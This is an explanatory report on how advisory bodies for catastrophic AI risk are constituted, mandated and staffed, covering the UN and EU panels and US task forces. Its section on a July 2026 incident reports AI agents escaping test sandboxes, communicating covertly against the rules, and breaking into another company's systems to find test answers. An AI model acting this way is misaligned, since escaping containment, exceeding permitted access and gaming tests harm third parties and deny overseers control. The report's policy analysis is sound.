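# Advisory Bodies on Catastrophic AI Risk: Constitution, Published Records and Structured Expert Judgement

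## What the advisory bodies are, and why their subject is hard to advise on

An advisory body is a group that a government or international organisation appoints to give it expert advice. It has no power to make decisions. Governments have relied on such groups for decades in nuclear safety, epidemics and climate science, where decision-makers cannot judge the evidence unaided. Most of the bodies for artificial intelligence are new. At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government announced that Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award for computer science, would chair what became the *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, the panel's purpose is to ensure that international deliberations draw on the best available evidence.

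These bodies study many effects of AI, most of them ordinary in scale. The hardest part of their work concerns catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable damage through misuse, accident or loss of human control. An example of misuse would be a terrorist group using a model's guidance to make and release a dangerous pathogen. An accident involves no intent to harm. For example, a grid operator might hand control of its network to an AI system that misreads a fault and blacks out a continent for weeks in midwinter. Loss of control would mean that AI systems pursue some aim after their developers can no longer stop them, for instance by copying themselves onto computers the developers do not run.

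The bodies divide the field in other ways. In November 2026, the EU's panel of scientific advisers discussed cyber risk, harmful manipulation, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A month earlier, a White House task force had settled on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Neither list has a separate heading for accidents.

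### Advisers and their neighbours

Unlike a regulator, an advisory body cannot make binding demands. The EU's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose AI in the AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI. The scientific panel advises the Office and can alert it to systemic risks. In the autumn of 2026, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, requests for information about incidents in which their models had escaped containment. The European Commission reported that panel members contributed questions to the Office's requests.

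Testing institutes produce measurements that advisers use. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026, CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some unreleased ones. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and also tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities.

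An auditor has the narrower job of checking one company against a standard or the company's own promises. The voluntary accord that President Trump reached with technology executives in September 2026 uses outside auditors in this way. A company's own safety committee answers to the firm's managers or directors. It can see internal material that no outsider sees, but it advises the company, and the government may never hear that advice.

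Some bodies fit more than one of these categories. CAISSI is an independent division of its department, yet officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Trump announced the White House task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, five days after ordering federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its named members are serving officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and its main job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. It counts as an advisory body because it must also report to the President on the risks. For help with those risks, it has turned to a conventional advisory body, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump established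 the present council by Executive Order 14177, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026).

### The bodies at work in late 2026

| Body | Who created it | Whom it advises | Main product | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly, by resolution 79/325 of August 2025 | UN member states | Scientific assessments; it scheduled the launch of a preliminary report for 1 July 2026 | United Nations |
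| AI Act scientific panel | The EU, under the AI Act; experts appointed in June 2026 | The EU's AI Office | Scientific advice on enforcement, and alerts about systemic risk | European Commission |
| *International AI Safety Report* | UK government, which commissioned its chair | Governments and the public | A survey of the science; first full report in January 2025 | *International AI Safety Report* |
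| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | President Trump, by executive order | The US President | Recommendations; the Super Intelligence Force is commissioning an AI risk report from it | White House and NDTV |
| Super Intelligence Force | President Trump, in October 2026 | The US President and his chief of staff | A report, due within 120 days, on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role | Eastern Eye |

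The *International AI Safety Report* is a publication, so the word "body" fits it loosely. The advisers behind it are Bengio, the experts who write under him, and a panel that advises him on the report's development. The panel has representatives from thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The two American bodies have the shortest timetable. The Force's 120 days, counted from the day of Trump's announcement, end at the beginning of February 2027.

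### Why catastrophic risk is hard to advise on

Insurers and safety engineers often estimate how frequently accidents happen by dividing the number of past accidents by the years of exposure. This method reveals little about AI catastrophes, because there have been none and the exposure is short. If catastrophes arrived at random, at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years would be e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 3/*T*. The public has used such systems widely for roughly four years, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At the usual 95 per cent standard, four years without a catastrophe exclude only rates above about 0.75 a year, and at that rate a catastrophe in any given year would be more likely than not.

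Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but the historical record can't be the reason, because it is equally compatible with that risk and with a rate of one catastrophe in a million years. It is also doubtful that the rate is constant. The models of late 2026 can do much that those of 2022 could not, so years without a catastrophe while systems were weak are poor evidence about how safe stronger systems will be.

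Nuclear engineers faced a similar lack of data when few reactors had run for long. They worked out the chains of failures that would lead to a meltdown and estimated the probability of each link from the observable failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. Nobody has a comparable parts list for a large AI model, and a developer may replace the model within months. Advisers are left with laboratory tests, near misses and expert opinion, and there is no rule that everyone accepts for converting any of these into a probability.

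Developers hold most of the evidence that exists. They have the unreleased models, the results of internal tests, and the logs of what their systems did and what happened when something went wrong. Outsiders see this material largely by invitation. CAISI tests models before release under agreements with the companies, which often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what a model can do. This is far better access than a university researcher normally gets, but it depends on the companies agreeing to it. An adviser who reads only published results sees only what a developer or a government chose to release.

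Many of the people best able to interpret the evidence work for the developers, or depend on them for money or access. Few universities can pay for the computing power needed to train and test the largest models, so experience with them is concentrated in a handful of firms. A panel may misread the evidence without these people's help, but they have a stake in what it concludes. According to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*, twelve of the first 13 members of the President's Council are leading technology executives.

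This stake could bias a company's account of the risks in either direction. A company might play down a danger to keep regulators away. It might also play one up to make its product seem more impressive, or because it expects to cope with new rules better than its rivals would. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called the warnings of prominent AI leaders alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*, while other critics accuse the same industry of resisting oversight. An adviser therefore cannot correct for the bias by raising or lowering industry estimates by a fixed amount.

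### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

All of this applied at once in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task by itself.

To test how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws, OpenAI gave them hacking tasks in a sandbox, an isolated software environment, and switched off safeguards that its commercial products carry. Metz and Stone trace the trouble to May in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. Agents began trying to escape their sandboxes and exchange messages, which the test rules forbade. By 26 May they had reached the open internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents caused an outage in their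 shared software in early July. In the middle of that month, they entered Hugging Face's systems and took source code and other private data.

The agents were looking for the answers to the test, which they expected to find in Hugging Face's datasets. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used a common message board, and some 700 of them took part in the attack.

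Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, eight weeks after the agents had first reached the internet, OpenAI announced that they were its own (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). On 26 August OpenAI gave its fullest public account, including what its staff had seen in May, and conceded that "some early signals" could have prompted it to act sooner.

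The incident is hard to use in estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Nobody died, so the count of catastrophes is still zero. One adviser might take it as a serious warning, because hundreds of agents left their sandbox, coordinated an attack and tried to keep their plans secret while the developer missed the signs. Another might answer that OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks with the usual safeguards off, and that the victim stopped them within days. The sandbox's failure weakens the second reading, because OpenAI was relying on the sandbox after removing the other protections. But even if the two advisers agreed on every fact, they could still disagree about how many incidents of this kind to expect for each catastrophe, because there is no record from which to work out that ratio.

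Even the number of near misses is uncertain. OpenAI described the episode as the "first known case" of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, said he believed it was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies report such incidents only if they choose to. The article also mentions smaller incidents reported by Anthropic and Meta.

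OpenAI held far more of the evidence than Hugging Face did. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the traces the intruders left on its machines, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) shows that this was not enough to identify the model. OpenAI had the agents' messages to one another, their written reasoning, the history since May, and the model that had done most of the work, which it had never released. If OpenAI had kept quiet, an advisory panel in July would have known that some autonomous system had attacked a company, but little about why.

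Three groups examined OpenAI's material on terms the company set: its own staff, outside advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike, and three researchers from two nonprofits. The nonprofit researchers, whose findings appeared as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), also depended on OpenAI, for access. The EU's scientific panel contributed its questions only after a special meeting on 9 October, about three months after the break-in. In the United States, the President's Council is responsible for the risk report, and its members include Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta.

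A government that wants useful advice on a risk of this kind has four design questions to settle. The first is the body's constitution, which covers who sets its questions, who must answer its advice, and who may sit on it when so many experts have a stake. The second is records, or whether the body should publish its minutes and the assumptions behind its advice. The third is elicitation, or how to draw numerical judgements from experts, and test them, when there is no frequency to calculate. The fourth is secrecy, or how much companies and governments may withhold from the advisers, and the advisers from the public.

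## Mandate and powers: who sets the question and who must answer

Even a capable panel can have little influence if nobody has to show it the evidence or respond to its conclusions. Much of its influence depends on five powers that a founding law or charter can grant separately: to choose its own questions, to obtain information, to publish without approval, to receive a reasoned reply, and to remain in place after a change of government.

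### The five powers and the case against each

A body that only answers requests depends on officials to know what to ask and to want the answer. A government trying to attract AI companies has little reason to commission a study of how their safeguards fail. A body that may also give advice without being asked, known as own-initiative advice, avoids this problem because it can investigate a worrying test result before any minister knows to ask about it.

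Scientific advisers risk drifting into policy. They may begin by asking how often AI agents escape their test environments and end by recommending that the government halt a company's training runs. That decision also depends on trade, defence and jobs, where they have no special knowledge and no mandate from voters. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) ask that scientific assessments address the issues policymakers face without prescribing what to do. This is easier with some findings than with others. An estimate that a safeguard fails once in a hundred attempts doesn't imply a particular policy, but a warning that a named model is dangerous nearly always implies that someone should restrict it.

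The case for giving advisers a right to information is that developers hold most of the evidence and do not always volunteer it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and other companies disclosed further breakouts by their agents, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. But each additional person who reads a company's files could leak trade secrets or details that an attacker could use. A company that expects a regulator to see its papers may also write less down, and may stop lending evaluators the models without safeguards that it now supplies by agreement. Advisers could limit that loss by relying on agreements for routine testing and compelling disclosure only for incidents, when a company has most reason to withhold information.

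The right to publish without approval matters most when a finding would embarrass the government. CAISSI, the American testing centre, used to release reports on how safely AI systems performed. It stopped, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings in deference to the industry. But the centre has also lost staff and has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, so understaffing could equally explain why the reports stopped. A legal right to publish would have made interference the less likely explanation. Such a right has two drawbacks: officials may confide less in a body that can publish what it learns, and a warning may reach attackers before the developer has fixed the flaw. A fixed delay deals with the second problem better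 than a veto, because a veto has no end date.

A duty to reply requires the decision-maker to state what it will do about a piece of advice and why, but not to follow the advice. An official who must sign an explanation of why a warning is mistaken has to read the warning first, and the advisers learn where their argument failed to convince. The common complaint is that this slows decisions in an emergency, such as AI agents spreading through hospital computers. That is a good reason to set the deadline after the emergency, for instance by letting the official act at once and explain within a month. It is harder to stop replies from becoming boilerplate, which a deadline cannot prevent.

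The last power is protection from being dissolved. Work on catastrophic risk builds up over many years, and advisers who fear for their body's future may soften what they write. A US president can create or dissolve an advisory council by executive order. Continuity is fragile even within one administration. In April 2026 CAISSI's new director lost the job within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The democratic objection to protection is that voters choose a government partly to change course, and a protected panel may go on defending the views of whoever appointed it. In AI, its members' knowledge also dates quickly. A permanent body whose members serve short terms meets part of this objection, provided the new members are not simply the government's friends.

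### The EU scientific panel

The EU's panel has some version of each power. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel and lists its tasks. These include sending alerts, helping to develop methods for evaluating models, and advising on which models pose systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). National authorities that police AI products can also ask it for help. Article 90 covers alerts, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed procedures.

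The European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act to abolish the panel, so a change of Commission would not end it. The panel's procedures are easier to change, because the Commission wrote them with the approval of a committee of national representatives and could revise the panel's size or voting thresholds in the same way. The Commission also decides whether to renew members when their two-year terms end.

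The panel was slow to start despite its basis in law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts for a year from August 2025, until it gained its full investigative powers. The European Commission's (2025) call for candidates set the panel's size at 60 members, the most the regulation allows. Applications closed in mid-September 2025, but the Commission did not announce the appointments until 1 June 2026, so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten months of that one-year period.

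The Commission, after consulting the chair, assigns members to each task. It may name a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. Members can also decide at any time to prepare an alert or take up another task themselves, but the regulation provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so a member who investigated a suspicious model on their own initiative would be unpaid. The Office also runs the panel's secretariat, jointly with the Commission's in-house science service, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. This arrangement gives the panel staff it would otherwise lack, but makes it dependent on the office it may have to criticise.

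The panel's two strongest formal powers are to seek a company's information and to issue a qualified alert. The thresholds below come from the European Commission's regulation, and the vote counts assume a panel of 60.

| | Request for a company's information | Qualified alert |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | A third of the members (20), who authorise the rapporteur | A simple majority of the members (31) |
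| What the panel must supply | Proof that the rapporteur cannot do the task otherwise, and that the request goes no further than necessary | The facts, the reasons for the alert and a contact point at the company |
| Time the AI Office has | Two weeks from a complete request | Two weeks from a complete alert |
| If the Office agrees | The Commission may question the company; the rapporteur and contributors may see the answer | The Office may seek information, evaluate the model or request measures from the company |
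| If the Office declines | It must give the panel its reasons | It closes the alert, with no stated duty to give reasons |

The European Commission's *Article 90* gives two grounds for an alert. Members must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model may meet those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 elementary arithmetic operations. The first ground sets a low standard of proof, but the risk must be concrete, so this ground suits a specific flaw better than a general fear that the next generation of models will be hard to control.

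Once members have drafted an alert, they vote. Read literally, the regulation measures the majority against the whole membership, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If only 40 of the 60 members took part, an alert would need the support of more than three quarters of them. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier warn in *How to design an AI ethics board*, a proposal for company boards, that a high majority or quorum can bias a board towards inaction. One possible remedy is a silence procedure, which the EU panel's rules of procedure may include. Under it, members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing.

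The panel then sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure interface. If the Office asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it. The Office must then decide whether to use its powers, and it must inform the AI Board, where the member states sit, before using them. If it goes ahead, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures.

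The Office does not have to investigate. The Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 163*) describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The duty to give reasons also seems backwards, because the Office must explain a refusal to request a document from a company but not a decision to close a majority's warning of danger. The Office may choose to give reasons, and some will be confidential, but a short written reply to the panel would take little work, and the two-week limit shows that the Commission expected the Office to examine alerts promptly.

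### What the panel has done so far

By early November the members had nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to the European Commission. At the special meeting of 9 October, they discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement (using AI systems to build better ones). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, took part. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the incidents as the first test of the Act's enforcement.

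The AI Office had already asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but the Office still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to the European Commission, panel members contributed to the requests, which covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security.

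The panel therefore reached the companies through the Office's own requests. The Commission's account does not mention the formal route, which needs the votes of 20 members. Working informally was probably faster, and it left the Office free to choose which of the experts' questions to send. Companies cannot disclose what they do not know by either route, and Virkkunen said that AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing.

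The panel's second regular meeting, on 23 November, was its first in person. The Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and on the subjects where it wanted scientific help. It also invited them to propose their own topics for discussion with the Office. Members spent the afternoon deciding the scope of their initial work, nearly six months after their appointment.

The Commission has announced no qualified alert. Neither its web page on the panel, as updated on 5 November, nor its account of the November meeting mentions one. A confidential alert is possible, since the regulation does not list alerts among the documents that the secretariat must publish, but it is more likely that there has been none. The Office was already questioning the two companies, so by issuing an alert about the same incidents the panel would have been pressing it to do what it was already doing.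 The panel may also have lacked the facts for an alert, which must identify a risk at Union level, because the Office was still trying to find out whether the incidents had affected the EU. Alerts exist for cases in which a majority of the panel sees a danger that the Office would rather not pursue, and no such case has publicly arisen.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump's task force advises from inside the government. Jay Clayton leads it alongside Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump told them to keep America's lead in AI and to protect the interests of Americans. Advice to slow down would be hard to reconcile with the first aim.

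The Force formally adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October 2026 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the Force's 120 days from that meeting, so they end on 12 February 2027, eleven days later than if counted from Trump's announcement. According to NDTV, the Force also commissioned the risk report from the President's science advisers at the meeting, and planned a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks and a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection.

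On 12 November the body's members discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents, and ways for operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. On 3 December they met six companies that had signed the voluntary White House accord and agreed dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December, and all are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

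An outside panel could hardly have worked this fast. The Force's members run agencies and can carry out their own proposals. Michael, for example, is responsible for building the early-warning system. But the Force agreed the accord's first deadlines before the risk report it had commissioned was public, and it had published no report of its own by the meeting of 3 December. If the science advisers conclude that auditors cannot detect the most dangerous behaviour, they will do so after the companies have already hired the auditors.

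The Force itself has hardly any of the five powers. The President set its subject and can dismiss its members, and his successor can dissolve it. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so the early-warning system will depend on companies' cooperation unless a member's agency uses its own powers. Accounts of the meetings do not mention any duty for the President to publish or answer the report. The science advisers are slightly more independent, but the Force set the areas they will cover, and its leaders are responsible for much of the policy that an honest report might criticise.

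When officials asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to the White House, some observers thought the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, according to the Associated Press. Advice from a trusted official may change a president's mind where a public letter from scientists would not, but it is less useful for finding out whether the president's policy is wrong.

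### The reactor safeguards committee

The United States has a much older model of independent technical advice in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The committee owes its standing to a dispute in 1956. It had told the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, that there was too little evidence to be confident in the safety of a fast reactor planned near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission granted a construction permit anyway and withheld the committee's letter from the public. In 1957 Congress wrote the committee into the Atomic Energy Act, required it to review every application to build or operate a power reactor, and opened its reports to the public except for classified parts.

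A licence application triggers the committee's review, which largely removes the problem of who sets the question. No official has to request a review, and the committee does not have to press for one. Applicants want a licence, so they have a strong reason to answer the committee's questions. Under NRC rules, the committee can also take up general safety issues on its own initiative. Its advice does not bind the NRC, but senior NRC staff customarily answer its letters in writing.

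Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed in May 2025, showed how far a president can reduce an advisory body without a new law. It required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to cut the personnel and functions of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the statutory minimum, and to limit the committee's licensing reviews to matters that are truly new or noteworthy. The committee and its duty to report on applications remained, because a president cannot repeal the Atomic Energy Act. The order affected what the statute doesn't require, including staff time and the freedom to look into matters that nobody had flagged.

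The order was meant to speed up licensing, and it has some merit, since a second full review of a design that the committee has already examined takes months and may find nothing. But it is hard to decide what is new. A change that looks routine to the applicant and the regulator may concern an outside engineer. If the regulator decides which issues are novel, it takes over the choice of questions, which the statute had settled.

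Neither the EU nor the United States issues licences for frontier AI models, so advisers there have no comparable trigger. The nearest equivalent in the AI Act is the notice a developer must give the Commission when a model reaches the threshold for systemic risk. If every such notice had to go to the scientific panel for a short opinion, the panel would have a steady supply of cases without a vote on each one. The work would also take up much of the time of the panel's 60 part-time experts, and the Commission would need to pay them for it.

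### Technical rigour and political legitimacy

Advice can fail because it is wrong, or because the people who must act on it do not accept it. Designers of new bodies often have to trade some protection against one failure for more protection against the other.

Schuett and colleagues compare internal and external ethics boards for companies. An internal board gets information more easily and understands how the firm works, but management can disband it, and its members have less protection if they give unwelcome advice. An external board is more independent, its promises are more credible to the public, and a contract can make its decisions binding. However, it takes longer to learn what is going on, and few companies are likely to accept one, because it would limit their power. When they wrote in April 2023, the only board they knew of that could bind its company was Meta's Oversight Board,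 which rules on what may appear on Facebook and Instagram. If Meta defied that board, the worst legal consequence would be liability for breach of contract.

A board without binding powers can still publish its view, or its members can resign. Nine of the eleven members of a board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for armed drones in schools without consulting them. Their resignations made the objection public, but members can resign only once, and in this case it effectively ended the board. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board which can hold special meetings only at the company's request cannot respond properly to an emergency. A public body with the same restriction would have the same problem, which a government could avoid by letting a set number of members call a meeting.

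International panels face a different version of the choice, because their readers are governments that distrust one another. Pouget and colleagues, whose paper came out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University in July 2024, concluded that no single body could satisfy every demand. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the model for political acceptance. Representatives of 195 governments approve each report's summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. The process usually takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the panel of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. Pouget and colleagues consider this a particular danger when scientists must assign likelihoods to future events, and much advice on AI catastrophe requires such estimates.

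The proposal was to run two processes. The United Nations would produce broad reports on AI's risks and benefits every several years, with governments closely involved. A separate body led by independent scientists would report every year on the risks of the most advanced systems. The two could share some experts and events, but the scientists would report without waiting for the diplomats. The plan is weakest when the reports disagree, because a government that dislikes the scientists' estimate could instead cite the slower and milder UN text, which other governments would also have signed.

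In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to combine the two in one institution. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would draft an annual report, drawing on the work of four specialist groups, and a council of 40 states would then review it. The council could add dissenting footnotes, and could change the wording if two thirds of its members (at least 27 states) approved each amendment. One displeased government therefore could not delete a finding, though a large bloc could. The specialist groups would publish their own reports as preliminary drafts before any state had a say, so readers could see what the council had altered. If the council could not reach consensus on final approval, the same two-thirds rule would apply, so 14 states could block the report.

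The current arrangement looks more like two processes than one. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* covers opportunities as well as risks, and the panel produced it within about a year of the General Assembly's resolution, far faster than the climate panel's cycle. The *International AI Safety Report* covers only general-purpose AI, and its chair has the final say over the text. Its early editions drew only on published sources and, as Pouget and colleagues noted, had no way to take in classified or proprietary data. No government has given either group of scientists the power to make a company hand over documents. The three members of the EU panel who are allowed to read a company's answers could know more than either group about an unreleased model.

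## Membership, independence and conflicts of interest

Many of the people who can interpret a developer's files have a stake in the industry. A government choosing members for an advisory body therefore seems forced either to exclude them and lose their knowledge or to include them and risk biased advice.

### How far the dilemma holds

The claim that the best-informed people have stakes in the industry is strongest for facts that only insiders know, such as how an unreleased model behaved in recent tests. It is weaker for the skill of interpreting those facts, which people outside the companies also have. Nonprofit researchers analysed the messages of OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, and government institutes in Britain and the United States test unreleased models. Stakes also vary greatly in size. A founder with billions of dollars in shares and a professor whose doctoral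 student once had a summer job at Google both have ties to the industry, but a rule that treated them alike would lose a great deal of knowledge for little gain in independence.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that committees lose expertise when they exclude people with conflicts of interest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, relies on committees of outside specialists, many of whom have worked for drug companies. Eastern Research Group, a consultancy that the FDA hired to study these conflicts, concluded in 2007 that the most expert advisers were the most likely to have needed a waiver of the conflict rules. Congress capped the number of waivers that year, then removed the cap in 2012 after complaints that the agency was struggling to fill seats.

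An advisory body can hear from an engineer without making them a member. The engineer can explain a test, answer questions and leave before the discussion starts, but then can't help the body notice that it has asked the wrong question. Suppose a panel had asked OpenAI in June 2026 whether its agents had attacked another company. The honest answer would have been no. Someone who had run such tests might have asked instead whether the agents had found a way to communicate with one another.

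### Whether stakes change votes

The FDA's committees also provide the best evidence on bias. Members cast non-binding votes on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the agency has published these votes along with members' ties to the drug's maker and its competitors.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73 per cent of them, at least one voting participant disclosed a conflict, but only 1 per cent of members withdrew. The researchers recounted the votes on particular drugs without the conflicted participants. In most meetings, the margin became less favourable to the drug, but the majority outcome never changed.

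Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) used a larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Members with financial ties only to the sponsor had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in the sponsor's favour as members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50 per cent chance of voting in favour, a member with ties only to the sponsor would have a 60 per cent chance. Members who sat on an advisory board of the sponsor but not of any competitor had about five times the odds, which would raise the chance from 50 to 83 per cent. The votes of members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not differ detectably from those of members with no ties.

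A bias of this size matters little when few members have it. If three members of a 13-member committee each had a 60 per cent chance of favouring the company, and the other ten were equally likely to vote either way, the company would win a majority about 57 per cent of the time, assuming members voted independently. With twelve biased members, it would win about 75 per cent of the time. This may be why Lurie and colleagues found shifted margins but no reversed decisions, and it suggests that the proportion of members with stakes deserves more attention than whether any member has one.

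Neither study can prove that money caused the votes. A cardiologist may consult for a company because they already admire its drugs, and would have voted for them without the payments. The agency had also screened out some people with the largest conflicts, so the figures may understate the link between money and votes among unscreened members.

The result is even harder to apply to AI. A drug's sponsor usually gains from approval and its competitors often lose, so ties to both may cancel out. But rival AI companies may have the same interest on a question such as whether frontier developers should need a licence, and an adviser with shares in all of them would then not be neutral. Some advisers on AI also own large parts of the companies their advice would affect, whereas FDA advisers typically had consulting fees, grants or modest investments. Pham-Kanter's sample cannot show whether bias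 keeps growing with the size of the stake, though a founder would probably be affected at least as much as a consultant.

### Independence from whom

Most disputes over conflicts of interest concern industry, but advisers can also depend on the government that appoints them, because it can dismiss them. Riddle (2026) reported in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* that the Trump administration had dismissed hundreds of the volunteer experts who advised federal agencies.

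Funders can influence an advisory body by choosing which work to pay for, even if everything the body publishes is accurate. A donor worried about rogue AI, for example, might fund a study of that subject and leave a study of AI-assisted fraud without staff. A body that refuses both industry money and government control usually relies on foundations, so it also has to consider its independence from funders.

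Advisers may also share a school of thought. If most members of a panel trained with the same people and read the same papers, they may overlook the same objections even if none has a financial interest. A declaration form is a poor remedy for this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does not count a sincerely held view as a conflict of interest unless the person stands to gain from it, and deals with differences of outlook by balancing its author teams. This seems right, since disqualifying everyone with a firm opinion on AI catastrophe would exclude most people who have studied it.

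### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the text of resolution 79/325, gives the UN's scientific panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The resolution restricts the panel to non-military uses of AI.

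The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. That is about 65 for each seat. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates with two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed 40 people, one for each seat.

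In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and the Inquirer reported that it also objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. The objection about transparency is partly justified. The UN published its criteria, but its account of the selection does not explain how reviewers ranked qualified candidates against each other. The list also had only as many names as there were seats, so the Assembly could not choose among candidates.

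Most of the members are academics. The United Nations' *Panel Members* also lists staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and Sberbank, a bank controlled by the Russian state. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls wide agreement that the panel needed protection from such companies, and doubts that it can be protected with these members on it. The limit of two members per employer does not prevent this, because there is no limit for the industry as a whole.

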